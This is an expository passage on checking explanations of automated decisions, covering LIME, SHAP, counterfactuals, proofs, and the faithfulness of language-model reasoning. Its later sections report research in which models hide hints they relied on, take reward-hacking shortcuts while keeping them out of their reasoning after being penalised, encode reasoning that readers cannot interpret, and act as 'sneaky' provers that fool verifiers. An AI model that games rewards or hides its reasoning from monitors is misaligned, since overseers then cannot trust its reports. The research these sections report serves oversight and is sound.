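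Each *z* is an altered copy, and *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which of the original facts the copy keeps. The squared term measures how far the formula's output is from the model's on that copy. The weight π(*z*) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, and the width σ determines how fast. Ω(*g*) penalises complicated formulas, for example by allowing only a few features. The formula is usually a weighted sum whose weights serve as the explanation.

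For Leila, let 1 stand for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Her file has eight possible versions, because she can pass or fail each of the three tests. If σ is so large that all eight count equally, the best formula is −0.25 plus 0.5 for each failed test. If σ is tiny, her own file and the three copies that change one test account for almost all of the fit. The model refuses all four, so the best formula is the constant 1, and every test gets a weight of zero.

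| Tests failed | Model's output | Formula with a large σ | Formula with a tiny σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 |

The first formula imitates the model well, since its value is above 0.5 exactly when the model refuses. The second is also computed correctly, but it would let the lender tell Leila that none of the three facts had any influence.

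A verifier who can run the model can repeat the fit if she knows the settings and random seed. She can also measure how often the formula and the model agree on nearby files. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest giving users such a measure, because a weighted sum may not be able to describe a model that behaves irregularly around the applicant. But the weights depend on σ, which has no correct value, so she can't establish that they are the right ones.

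SHAP, another popular method, compares the applicant with a reference group and divides the difference in output among the features. If the reference group passes every test, each of Leila's failures accounts for a third of the refusal. If the reference group fails only the postcode test, her income and job account for half each, and her postcode for nothing. A lender that wanted to hide the postcode test could therefore choose approved customers from her area as the reference group. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which changing the reference group moves nearly all the importance from one feature to another.

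Even accurate feature weights give an applicant weak grounds for contesting a refusal. LIME might indicate, for example, that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* classes this as an inaccurate estimate, but LIME shows only that the model makes it for some application similar to hers, not necessarily for hers.

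### Counterfactuals

Leila has to pass two tests to get the loan, so she has three shortest counterfactuals. She could change her income and job record, her income and postcode, or her job record and postcode.

A verifier can check that a counterfactual is true by running the model once on the changed file. Checking that no smaller change would change the decision takes more work. Leila's case needs three more runs, one for each single change. With 20 yes-or-no features, ruling out every change to three or fewer takes 1,350 runs. If features such as income can take any value, no finite number of runs is enough.

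*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows why it matters whether a counterfactual is the nearest one. Any counterfactual shows a refused applicant the model's output for a single file. If it is the nearest, she also learns that the model refuses every file closer to her own. Suppose a lender truthfully tells a man that it would have approved him with an income of €2,000 and 24 months in his job. If he returns with €2,050 and 25 months, a sufficiently irregular model could refuse him again. The programs that generate counterfactuals in practice search for a close one but don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

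### Minimal sufficient reasons

Any two of Leila's failures force a refusal, so the refusal has three minimal sufficient reasons: income and job, income and postcode, and job and postcode. Each is true, and none can be shortened, because one failure isn't enough.

To check a reason, a verifier has to confirm that the model refuses every file containing the reason's facts. In Leila's case only one test is left to vary, so two runs are enough. If a reason fixes three of 20 yes-or-no features, the other 17 can vary in 131,072 ways. Checking that a reason is minimal is easier if the lender supplies, for each fact in the reason, an approved file that contains all the others.

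A program can find a reason by fixing all the facts, then testing them one at a time. It leaves a fact free if the refusal is still certain without it, and otherwise fixes it again. If the program tests Leila's income first, the reason it finds is her job and postcode, but if it tests her postcode first, the reason is her income and job. The order in which the program tests the features determines which reason she gets.

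For a neural network, each of these steps requires checking whether any change to the free features could reverse the output. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that this check is NP-complete and that finding a minimal reason takes about one such check per input feature. One approved file that contains all the facts in a false reason is enough to refute it, but a true reason may have no short proof, like the hard-to-certify refusals discussed earlier.

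One way to reduce the computation is to merge neurons that behave alike and analyze the smaller network that results. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* constructs this network so that any reason proved sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, though the reason may include facts that are unnecessary for the original. *FAME* (2026) also uses a simplified description of the network, and measures how far its reasons could be from minimal. It produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Exact methods are impractical for a network of that size.

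Proofs for neural networks often let the free features vary only within a small range around their actual values. This limit may be sensible for a photograph, but for a loan the proof would show only that Leila's income and job guarantee a refusal as long as her other details change slightly. That is a much weaker claim than saying they guarantee a refusal whatever her other details are.

### Choosing among true reasons

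The lender can tell Leila that it refused her because of her income and her time in the job. Those two facts force a refusal, so the statement would pass checks for sufficiency and minimality, but it omits the postcode test. If she finds a better-paid job, she will pass the income test but still fail the tests for time in the job and postcode, and the lender will refuse her again.

If a lender runs 20 tests and refuses anyone who fails at least ten, an applicant who fails all of them has 184,756 minimal sufficient reasons for the refusal. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that the number of such reasons can grow exponentially even for shallow decision trees, which reach a result after a few questions. It also finds that two reasons for the same output can have little in common. A lender can cite a legal limit on the number of reasons in a letter to justify leaving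 most of them out.

Some of the reasons are redundant because features can depend on each other. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) takes these dependencies into account. If failing both the income test and the job test forces a refusal, and everyone who fails the income test also fails the job test, then the explanation only needs to mention income. When two reasons apply to exactly the same people, the method keeps only one. This shortens the list, but somebody still has to choose which reason to keep.

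The lender could avoid the choice by disclosing the complete reason, a logical formula that covers every sufficient reason at once. Leila's would be that she failed all three tests and that any two failures lead to a refusal. The formula also gives her the counterfactuals, because she can see that she has to pass at least two of the tests for none of the three reasons to hold. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) shows how to compute complete reasons efficiently for decision trees. For a model with dozens of features, the formula could be too long for a letter.

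A provider can also choose which counterfactual to report. Bordt and colleagues generated more than 100 for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as reporting a counterfactual that doesn't come first under the provider's own ranking. In its example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The lender prefers counterfactuals with the fewest changes, and the one it ranks first changes her income to €28,000 and her sex to male. The lender instead reports one that changes three features: her income to €26,000, her job to permanent and her age to 31.

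If an auditor objects, the lender can claim to have used another ranking, such as overall distance after scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1. The reported counterfactual is 1.025 away by that measure and the one that changes her sex is 1.044 away, so the reported one comes first. Both rankings are standard, and the auditor can't tell that the lender chose this one after seeing the results.

Hinns and colleagues also used census data to test whether an auditor could detect a provider that secretly avoided changes to sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor found no conflicts with the provider's stated ranking in ten cases, but found eight in 100 cases. Detection was harder when the auditor didn't know the random seeds. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the runs that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted runs, so their results didn't look suspicious.

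They therefore recommend fixed, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking later. Before receiving any applications, the lender could commit to its model, method, ranking and tie-breaking rule. It could also let each applicant contribute to the random seed. The lender could still commit to a ranking that always leaves out postcodes, but that choice would be on record, and a court could ask the lender to defend it.

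### Models built to produce harmless explanations

A lender can also design the model itself to mislead the explanation method. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP create often combine facts in ways that real files don't. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can use this difference to recognise the copies and treat them fairly while discriminating against real people. One of the paper's models classified defendants in Florida by race alone. In the most successful version of the attack, LIME ranked a meaningless feature first for every defendant in the test, and SHAP did so for 84% of them.

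Later work has extended this attack and improved the defences. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes another method, in which the operator of an unfair model presents a simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs but appears fair. According to the survey, researchers proved in 2022 that this remains possible even when everyone can see the original model's outputs, if auditors rely on explanations instead of inspecting the model. In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated the experiment on defendants and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that detect the hidden bias substantially better. These combinations help against existing attacks, but an operator who knows which one the auditor uses could try to design a model that evades it.

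Bordt and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than deliberate attacks. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants to find the model's faults, from adversarial ones, where the provider expects the recipient to use the explanation against them. LIME works well in cooperative settings. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the program relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". The program's developers would want to know this, but a lender facing a discrimination claim might not want its applicants to learn of a similar fault in its model.

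Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Four standard methods gave different explanations of the same output for the same person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. In another test, SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same type of model trained on random answers. A lender can therefore get a convenient explanation through ordinary technical choices that an examiner could not call fraud.

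They conclude that an examiner with access to the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. This is convincing for an auditor, who could immediately expose Slack's model by comparing its outputs for real defendants of different races, and could discover the postcode test by changing only the postcode in a few hundred files. It is less convincing for Leila, who can't run the model. A counterfactual at least gives her a definite claim that an auditor can later test.

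### Auditing from the outside

Applicants who can't run the model could pool their decision letters to check its explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many letters they would need. They treat an explanation as a simple rule together with the region where it should hold, such as all files similar to the applicant's. An auditor receives a random sample of files, each with its decision and explanation, and estimates how often the rules fail to match the model's decisions within their regions.

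The auditor can test a rule only on people who fall within its region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of all applicants, the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Suppose the lender claims to refuse everyone who fails both the income and the job test, and a tenth of applicants fail both. The auditor would find about 100 relevant cases in a thousand letters, but would need about a million letters to find one if only one applicant in a million failed both.

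With many features, the regions can become extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple example with *d* features in which, for some files, a rule of the type LIME produces is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or applies to a region containing at most a share 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 20 features, that share is less than one person in a billion. They conclude that in such cases groups of applicants can't verify the explanations, and that an auditor needs access to the model.

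This result doesn't cover SHAP, and it assumes the auditor can't choose which files to test. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also accept that anchors can be audited when there are few features. An anchor is a rule such as "income below €1,800 and less than two years in the job" that leads to the same decision for most of the people it covers. If everyone the rule covers gets the same decision, the anchor is a sufficient reason for that decision.

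Günther and colleagues ask what recipients could learn even if every explanation were honest and exact. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other files that the decision alone allows. If the recipient knows nothing about how complicated the model is, LIME-style weights, SHAP values, anchors with exceptions and ordinary counterfactuals are all uninformative, because a sufficiently complicated model could produce the same explanation for Leila and decide everyone else's case in any way. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't change this.

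This standard of informativeness is strict because it counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Many explanations that agree could still make some models much less likely than others. Explanations that fail the standard become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple. For example, SHAP values become informative for a decision tree if the recipient knows the maximum number of tests it can apply, which a lender could disclose without disclosing the tree. Exceptionless anchors and nearest counterfactuals are informative even without such knowledge, because they fix the decision for a whole region of inputs.

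### Proving that LIME was run correctly

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check an explanation while keeping the model secret. A lender commits to its model and to LIME's settings before it receives any applications. It then sends each applicant a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed model for both and followed LIME's procedure for the explanation.

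The proof has to cover four steps:

1. Sampling. The lender has committed to a secret random number, and the applicant sends another. A hash function computes the altered copies from their sum, so the lender can't try several samples and keep the most convenient.
2. Weighting. The proof looks up each copy's weight in a table of exponentials, as zkGPT does.
3. Running the model. The proof covers the model's output for every altered copy, of which there were 300 in the main experiments.
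4. Fitting. The lender proves that its formula is close to the best possible one.

The fourth step uses the idea behind the multipliers that certified the best plan for the flats. The lender supplies extra numbers from which the checker calculates a lower bound on the score of any formula, where the score is the formula's error plus a penalty for complexity. This avoids repeating the whole search for the best formula inside a proof, which would take a lot of computation. Suppose the lender's formula scores 4.02 and the bound is 4.00. No formula can score below 4.00, so the lender's is within 0.02 of the best. The small gap allows for rounding.

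With standard LIME and small neural networks, the proofs took at most 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and were no larger than 13 kilobytes. The networks had two layers of 16 neurons and took between 14 and 23 input features. Rounding their weights lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Because each explanation requires hundreds of runs of the model, a large model would need far more computation.

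A valid proof shows that the lender followed LIME's procedure, but LIME can still misdescribe the model. With a tiny σ, the lender could give a valid proof for an explanation that says none of the three tests influenced Leila's refusal. The commitment prevents the lender from choosing σ specifically for her, but it could have tried several values on past applicants and committed to the one that best hid the postcode test. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a model trained to produce harmless explanations would pass. They suggest having the lender prove how it trained the model, but leave this to other work.

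They also tested a variant, BorderLIME, that first searches for a nearby file with the opposite decision and fits the formula around that file. This avoids the zeros in Leila's case, because the copies then include both approvals and refusals. The proofs took nearly five minutes, and the explanations were at least as faithful as those of standard LIME. But Leila has three equally close approved files. If the search finds the one that changes her income and her job, a narrow fit around it gives her postcode a weight of zero. That file fails only the postcode test, and passing it wouldn't change the approval.

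### Using a model that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to such explanations in important decisions because they can be "misleading and often wrong" (quoted by Günther and colleagues). She proposed using an interpretable model, whose calculation people can follow, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard. Such a model is its own explanation, so the lender has no separate approximation to manipulate. Theory supports this proposal, since simple models are the ones whose explanations are informative and whose complete reasons are easiest to compute.

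One objection to using a simple model is that it may be less accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to work with any model partly because many of the best models of the time were not interpretable. How much accuracy a lender would lose depends on the data. In two of the tests by Bordt and colleagues, on diabetes and breast cancer data, linear regression did about as well as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Results from two small medical datasets are weak evidence about lending, but Hinns and colleagues point out that retail banks have long used linear scorecards. A lender that wants to use a more complicated model can be asked to show how many more applicants the model classifies correctly.

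Another reply is that simple types of model can still be hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow a weighted sum with hundreds or thousands of features. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* cites Grote and Paulo's related argument that we can't assume laypeople have the statistical and specialist knowledge needed to interpret explanations correctly. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research testing this in an adversarial setting.

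A lender can also disclose selectively when its rule is simple. Leila's lender uses a rule that fits in one sentence, but it can still choose which of three true reasons to give for refusing her. Publishing the rule would let her work out all three, but it would also show other applicants which two tests are easiest to pass. She depends on the lender's choice of reason if the rule stays secret.

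## Written reasons from language models

A language model can decide a case and write the reasons for the decision. Suppose Ana's city gives such a model its housing policy and her file. The model first writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then a refusal and a letter giving reasons for it. The letter may cite the right clause and add up her payslips correctly, but that doesn't show that the reasons in it led to the refusal.

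A language model produces text one token at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. If it writes its reasoning before it writes "refuse", the reasoning can influence the decision, but so can anything in Ana's file, including a postcode that the reasoning never mentions. If it decides first and explains afterwards, it produces reasons to fit the decision. In both cases, the stated reasons may differ from whatever determined the decision. A zero-knowledge proof that the city ran the model correctly wouldn't rule this out, because a correctly run model can still produce an unfaithful letter.

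Written reasoning is still useful evidence. An auditor who reads "this postcode is on the fraud list" in the reasoning for a hundred refusals has probably found the postcode filter. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be highly informative for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation. The auditor learns much less from finding no mention of postcodes, and several tests can show how much less.

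### Planting a hint

The most common test adds something to the input that should not count, then looks for it in the reasons. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, using hints such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. An auditor could apply it to the city's model in four steps:

1. Have the model decide a case.
2. Add a hint to the file, such as a note that a caseworker suspects fraud, and have the model decide again.
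3. Keep only the cases in which the decision changes to the one the hint suggests.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If the note turns 200 approvals into refusals and the reasoning cites it in 80 of them, the rate is 40%. The other 120 applicants would receive reasons that leave out what caused their refusal.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detailed reasoning is not necessarily faithful.

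Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did, so an agency can't assume that a larger model gives more faithful reasons.

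The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to someone's opinion (53.9%). An agency's files are full of similar influences, such as earlier decisions and officials' comments. Acknowledgment may also depend on whether a hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

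A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Ana receives only the final answer, so the city should keep the reasoning for auditors and publish a commitment to it. Keyword searches can mislead, however, because a model may mention a hint without acknowledging that it followed the hint.

More careful methods also disagree. When Young had three automatic methods judge the same 10,276 cases, their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about someone's opinion, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance. This disagreement alone can't explain the 50-point gap between the best and worst models, but a gap of five points would mean little.

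*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the caseworker's note leads the model to check Ana's payslips more closely, and it refuses her because of income it had overlooked. Reasoning that cited this income but left out the note would be faithful but incomplete. That is better than an invented reason, but Ana still can't challenge a note she doesn't know about.

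### Editing the reasoning or the file

Another test, which Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023 on Claude models, alters the model's reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. The model continues from the altered text, and the tester compares the new answer with the original.

Suppose the reasoning about Ana reads "her income averages €1,520 and the limit is €1,400". An auditor changes the first figure to €1,250 and lets the model continue from there. If it now approves her, the decision depended on that sentence. If it still refuses her, the sentence may have had no effect on the decision, or the model may have corrected the figure from the payslips. Deleting the sentence instead avoids introducing an error, but the model can still work out the average without writing it down.

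Paraphrasing a model's written reasons should not change its decision. If it does, the decision depends on the wording as well as the content. This is a warning sign because Roger and Greenblatt have shown that models can encode reasoning steps in text in ways human readers can't interpret.

Reasoning can pass the editing test and fail the hint test. For example, a caseworker's note might lead the model to count a payment twice, and the inflated total might lead to a refusal. Correcting the total would reverse the decision, so the reasoning mattered, but the reasoning never mentions the note. Lanham and colleagues also found that the influence of the reasoning on the answer varied substantially between tasks, so an agency has to test its model on its own kind of case.

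In a third test, the auditor changes the file instead of the reasoning. The auditor removes the reason stated in the letter, for example by lowering Ana's income to €1,300, and asks for a new decision. In the clinical-trial experiments described earlier, language models working without a solver often refused again. The auditor can also change a fact that the letter doesn't mention, such as the postcode. If that reverses the decision, the letter left out a fact that affected it.

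Because language models usually generate text partly at random, the auditor should run each version of the file several times. Suppose the model refuses the original file in 90% of runs and the edited one in 80%. If the auditor ran each version only once, a refusal would turn into an approval 0.9 · 0.2 = 18% of the time, even though the edit makes little difference.

### Penalising what the model writes

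An obvious response to bad reasoning is to penalise it in training. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any product. Developers often penalise reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. In this run, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

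The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less, measured by how often related terms appeared, but features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them in its reasoning. If the total rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end and didn't mention about 46 of them. An overseer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen them fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that the model was improving. This estimate is rough because the 26% refers to typical features, not a count of shortcuts.

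In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, though the evidence comes from one small run.

A city that rewards good-looking justifications could cause the same problem. Suppose reviewers mark down any reasoning that mentions a postcode, and the city trains its model on their marks. The model can improve its marks by ignoring postcodes or by just not mentioning them, and its marks would be the same either way. Training on the decisions would be safer. The city could give the model pairs of files that differ only in the postcode and penalise it when its decisions differ. It could then leave the reasoning unmarked and use it as evidence.

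A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer even when the reasoning isn't graded during training. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models for their results during training, the models learned to exploit hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the CoTControl benchmark didn't exist yet. An operator could instruct a model with this ability to keep postcodes out of its written reasoning.

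Future models may also do more of their work outside the text, so their written reasoning could reveal less of it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models.

### Cited sources

Citations let the reader check a model's claims against a source the model did not write. Suppose Ana's letter states that her disability allowance counts as income and cites clause 12 of the housing policy. A verifier has to answer three questions about this citation.

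A program can check that a cited source exists by looking up clause 12 in the version of the policy that the city committed to. It can also compare any quotation with the clause word for word. These checks catch invented clauses and altered quotations.

Someone has to read the cited clause, and the provisions that modify it, to check that it supports the sentence. Clause 12 might count only allowances above €200 a month, or clause 31 might exempt disability allowances. A second language model can do the first reading, but it may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the letter. Even a formal rule with a correct citation can leave out part of its source, like the CalFresh rule that gave only one of two income limits for a single person.

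The model might have refused Ana because of her postcode and then found clause 12 to justify the refusal. To test whether it relied on the clause, an auditor could delete it and ask for a new decision, but the model may have learned the policy in training, in which case deletion changes nothing. Replacing the clause with one that exempts the allowance is more informative. If the model still refuses her and cites the altered clause, it did not rely on the clause's content.

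Even a low error rate per citation can produce many faulty letters. If each citation is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a letter with eight citations has no citation errors about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). The letter can also omit a source that favours Ana, and checking its citations won't reveal the omission.

### Models that prove their answers

A verifier can sometimes do without the model's reasons and require a proof that the answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to supply such proofs. They call a model self-proving if it can usually prove its answers correct to a fixed verification program that people wrote and analysed in advance. The model receives an input *x* and returns an answer *y*. The verifier then sends the model a series of queries, each of which may depend on the previous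 replies, and accepts or rejects *y*. In the simplest version, the verifier sends no queries and the model attaches a certificate to its answer.

Two guarantees apply, and they differ in an important way. The first is the verifier's soundness: whatever the input and whoever the prover is, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer is at most *s*, a small number that the designer can calculate. The second, called verifiability, belongs to the model:

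for an input *x* drawn at random from the expected cases, Pr[the verifier accepts the model's answer] ≥ β.

Average accuracy and verifiability both describe how a model does across many cases. If a model is right 99% of the time, Ana can't tell whether her case is in the other 1%. Soundness protects her in her own case, even if the model is badly trained or its owner has tampered with it. It also doesn't depend on which cases are typical. If the city's applicants change and the model does worse on the new ones, the verifier will reject more answers, but it won't become more likely to accept a wrong one.

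Amit and colleagues tried the idea on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The certificate is the pair of multipliers described earlier, for which *s* is zero. They tested a tiny language model with 6.3 million weights on 1,000 pairs of numbers that were not in its training data.

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
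| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitating accepted proofs, then rewards from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating accepted proofs that show intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The last model gave a correct answer without an acceptable proof for about 26 of the 1,000 pairs, so a rejected answer may still be correct. An agency would need a fallback for rejected answers, such as another attempt or a decision by an official.

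To train by imitation, developers need a supply of accepted proofs. They can run a conventional program that produces them, or work backwards by choosing a solution first and constructing a problem to fit it. Working backwards can teach the model patterns specific to how the problems were constructed instead of a general method. Training by reward needs no examples, but the model learns only from proofs that the verifier accepts, so it must already succeed some of the time. Training by reward is also slow. In one experiment, it took four million training steps to raise the share of accepted proofs from about 40% to 79%.

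Developers have since widely adopted this kind of reward, usually under the name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards". Amit and colleagues list medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics among its uses. Training with a verifier doesn't by itself make later answers checkable. Someone still has to run a sound verifier on each answer, and many training set-ups check answers against a known solution, which nobody has for a new case.

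*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) develops proofs of statistical claims about a model's average behavior. The model's owner can produce such a proof by running the model on enough inputs. The proof could help a regulator decide whether to allow the model, but Ana could not use it to check whether her own refusal is correct.

### Which decisions have a suitable verifier?

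A verifier needs an exact definition of a correct answer, and checking an answer should take much less work than finding one. Ana's means test has an exact definition, but the verifier could average her payslips itself, so a self-proving model would add nothing. Assigning families to flats is a better use, because the best plan can be hard to find but easy to check. There is no exact definition of when a county "reasonably anticipates" someone's income, so no program can verify the answer soundly.

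In theory, interactive proofs cover every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory. That includes the refusals with no known short certificate, such as a claim that the city can't divide its officers into three panels. But the honest prover may need an impossible amount of computing time.

*Doubly efficient* proofs avoid this by keeping the work manageable for both sides. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes using them to oversee AI systems instead of having two models argue in front of a judge. They rely on GKR, the protocol for layered calculations mentioned earlier, and work best for calculations that a computer can split into many parts and run at the same time. They still need an exact definition. Amit and colleagues note that their current methods require a separate model for each type of problem.

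### Training the verifier as well

If nobody can write a suitable verifier, developers can train one. In a prover–verifier game, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, one model learns to write convincing solutions while another learns to judge them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea at OpenAI to school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round has two stages:

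1. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A large prover learns to play two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

The new solutions then become training data for the next round's verifier, which has to learn to spot the latest tricks.

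Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each. When they trained the prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. After the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and more of the solutions were correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the other prover.

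The trained verifier is not sound in the strict sense. Kirchner and colleagues attacked verifiers of different sizes by training new sneaky provers against them. A verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the initial round, but one trained with a thousandth remained exploitable until round four. They point out that there is no simple way to test a verifier against all possible sneaky provers. Making the verifier as large as the prover didn't help, perhaps because a prover can predict the mistakes of a similar model more easily.

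Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game. The models were small and older, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

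They call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, which it did 99.8% of the time. This is a much weaker requirement than giving the same reasons, since a translation that explained a postcode-based refusal with an argument about income would still count as faithful. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check whether a solution is correct, from an explanation of how the model reached it. Both designs can support the claim that a refusal is correct, but neither shows why the system refused.

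An agency might also use an existing language model as the verifier without training it for the task. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that this verifier may reject good answers or miss flawed arguments when a subject is near the limit of its ability. The paper therefore claims no formal soundness and tests whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice. An agency could use the verdicts to choose which cases an official should review, but a decision the verifier accepts could still be wrong.

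People are fallible verifiers too. Zhang and Sedoc (2025) analysed a person questioning a language model as an interactive proof, assuming that the person can recognise valid answers and find errors before getting tired. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that their analysis also assumes the rounds of questioning are independent. If a reviewer misses a flaw in 30% of rounds and the rounds are independent, the chance that she misses it five rounds in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if she misses it because she doesn't know about a relevant exemption, she will probably miss it every time.

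## Checking a justification and finding what it leaves out

A fixed list of questions can direct a verifier to things that a justification doesn't mention. The same six questions apply to a letter, a certificate and a cryptographic proof:

1. Is the claim the one that matters? Ana can answer this from the letter and the justification. If she thinks the city counted her gross income, a proof that it ran its program on her file doesn't help her.
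2. Did the city fix the rule beforehand? Anyone can check that the justification refers to the commitment the city published in December. To read the rule, a court or an auditor needs the opening key.
3. Are the inputs true? Ana needs the data that the program read about her, and can compare them with her payslips. An auditor who wants to do this for many people needs records from employers or the tax office.
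4. Is this decision in the record? Ana can look for it in the city's published list of commitments. To find out whether other decisions are missing, an auditor needs a second record that the city didn't write.
5. Does the checker accept? Anyone who has the justification and the checker can run it, though a long solver log may need a more powerful computer than Ana's.
6. Is the checker itself sound? Specialists need its source code and, for a zero-knowledge proof, the constraints, since one missing constraint can let a false proof through. Ana and the court have to rely on specialists, so they should be able to choose their own.

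If an early answer is no, the later ones hardly matter. A flawless proof about someone else's income doesn't justify Ana's refusal.

According to Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a claim is definite enough to check if it names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The parties have to agree on all of this before anyone reads the records. In the paper's example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. An auditor can check a narrower version, which covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a named policy.

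The auditor can then judge each claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. Suppose the city claims that it tested the income of everyone it refused in March. A single refusal without an income test contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that she has seen every refusal and that each one included the test. If the city has lost a week of records and the remaining refusals all include the test, the claim is undecidable, and she should name the missing records instead of guessing what was in them.

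### How many cases an auditor has to draw

An auditor who can't check every decision can draw a sample. Suppose 1% of the city's justifications are false and she draws cases at random, each independently of the others. The chance that *n* cases are all sound is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one false justification, she needs

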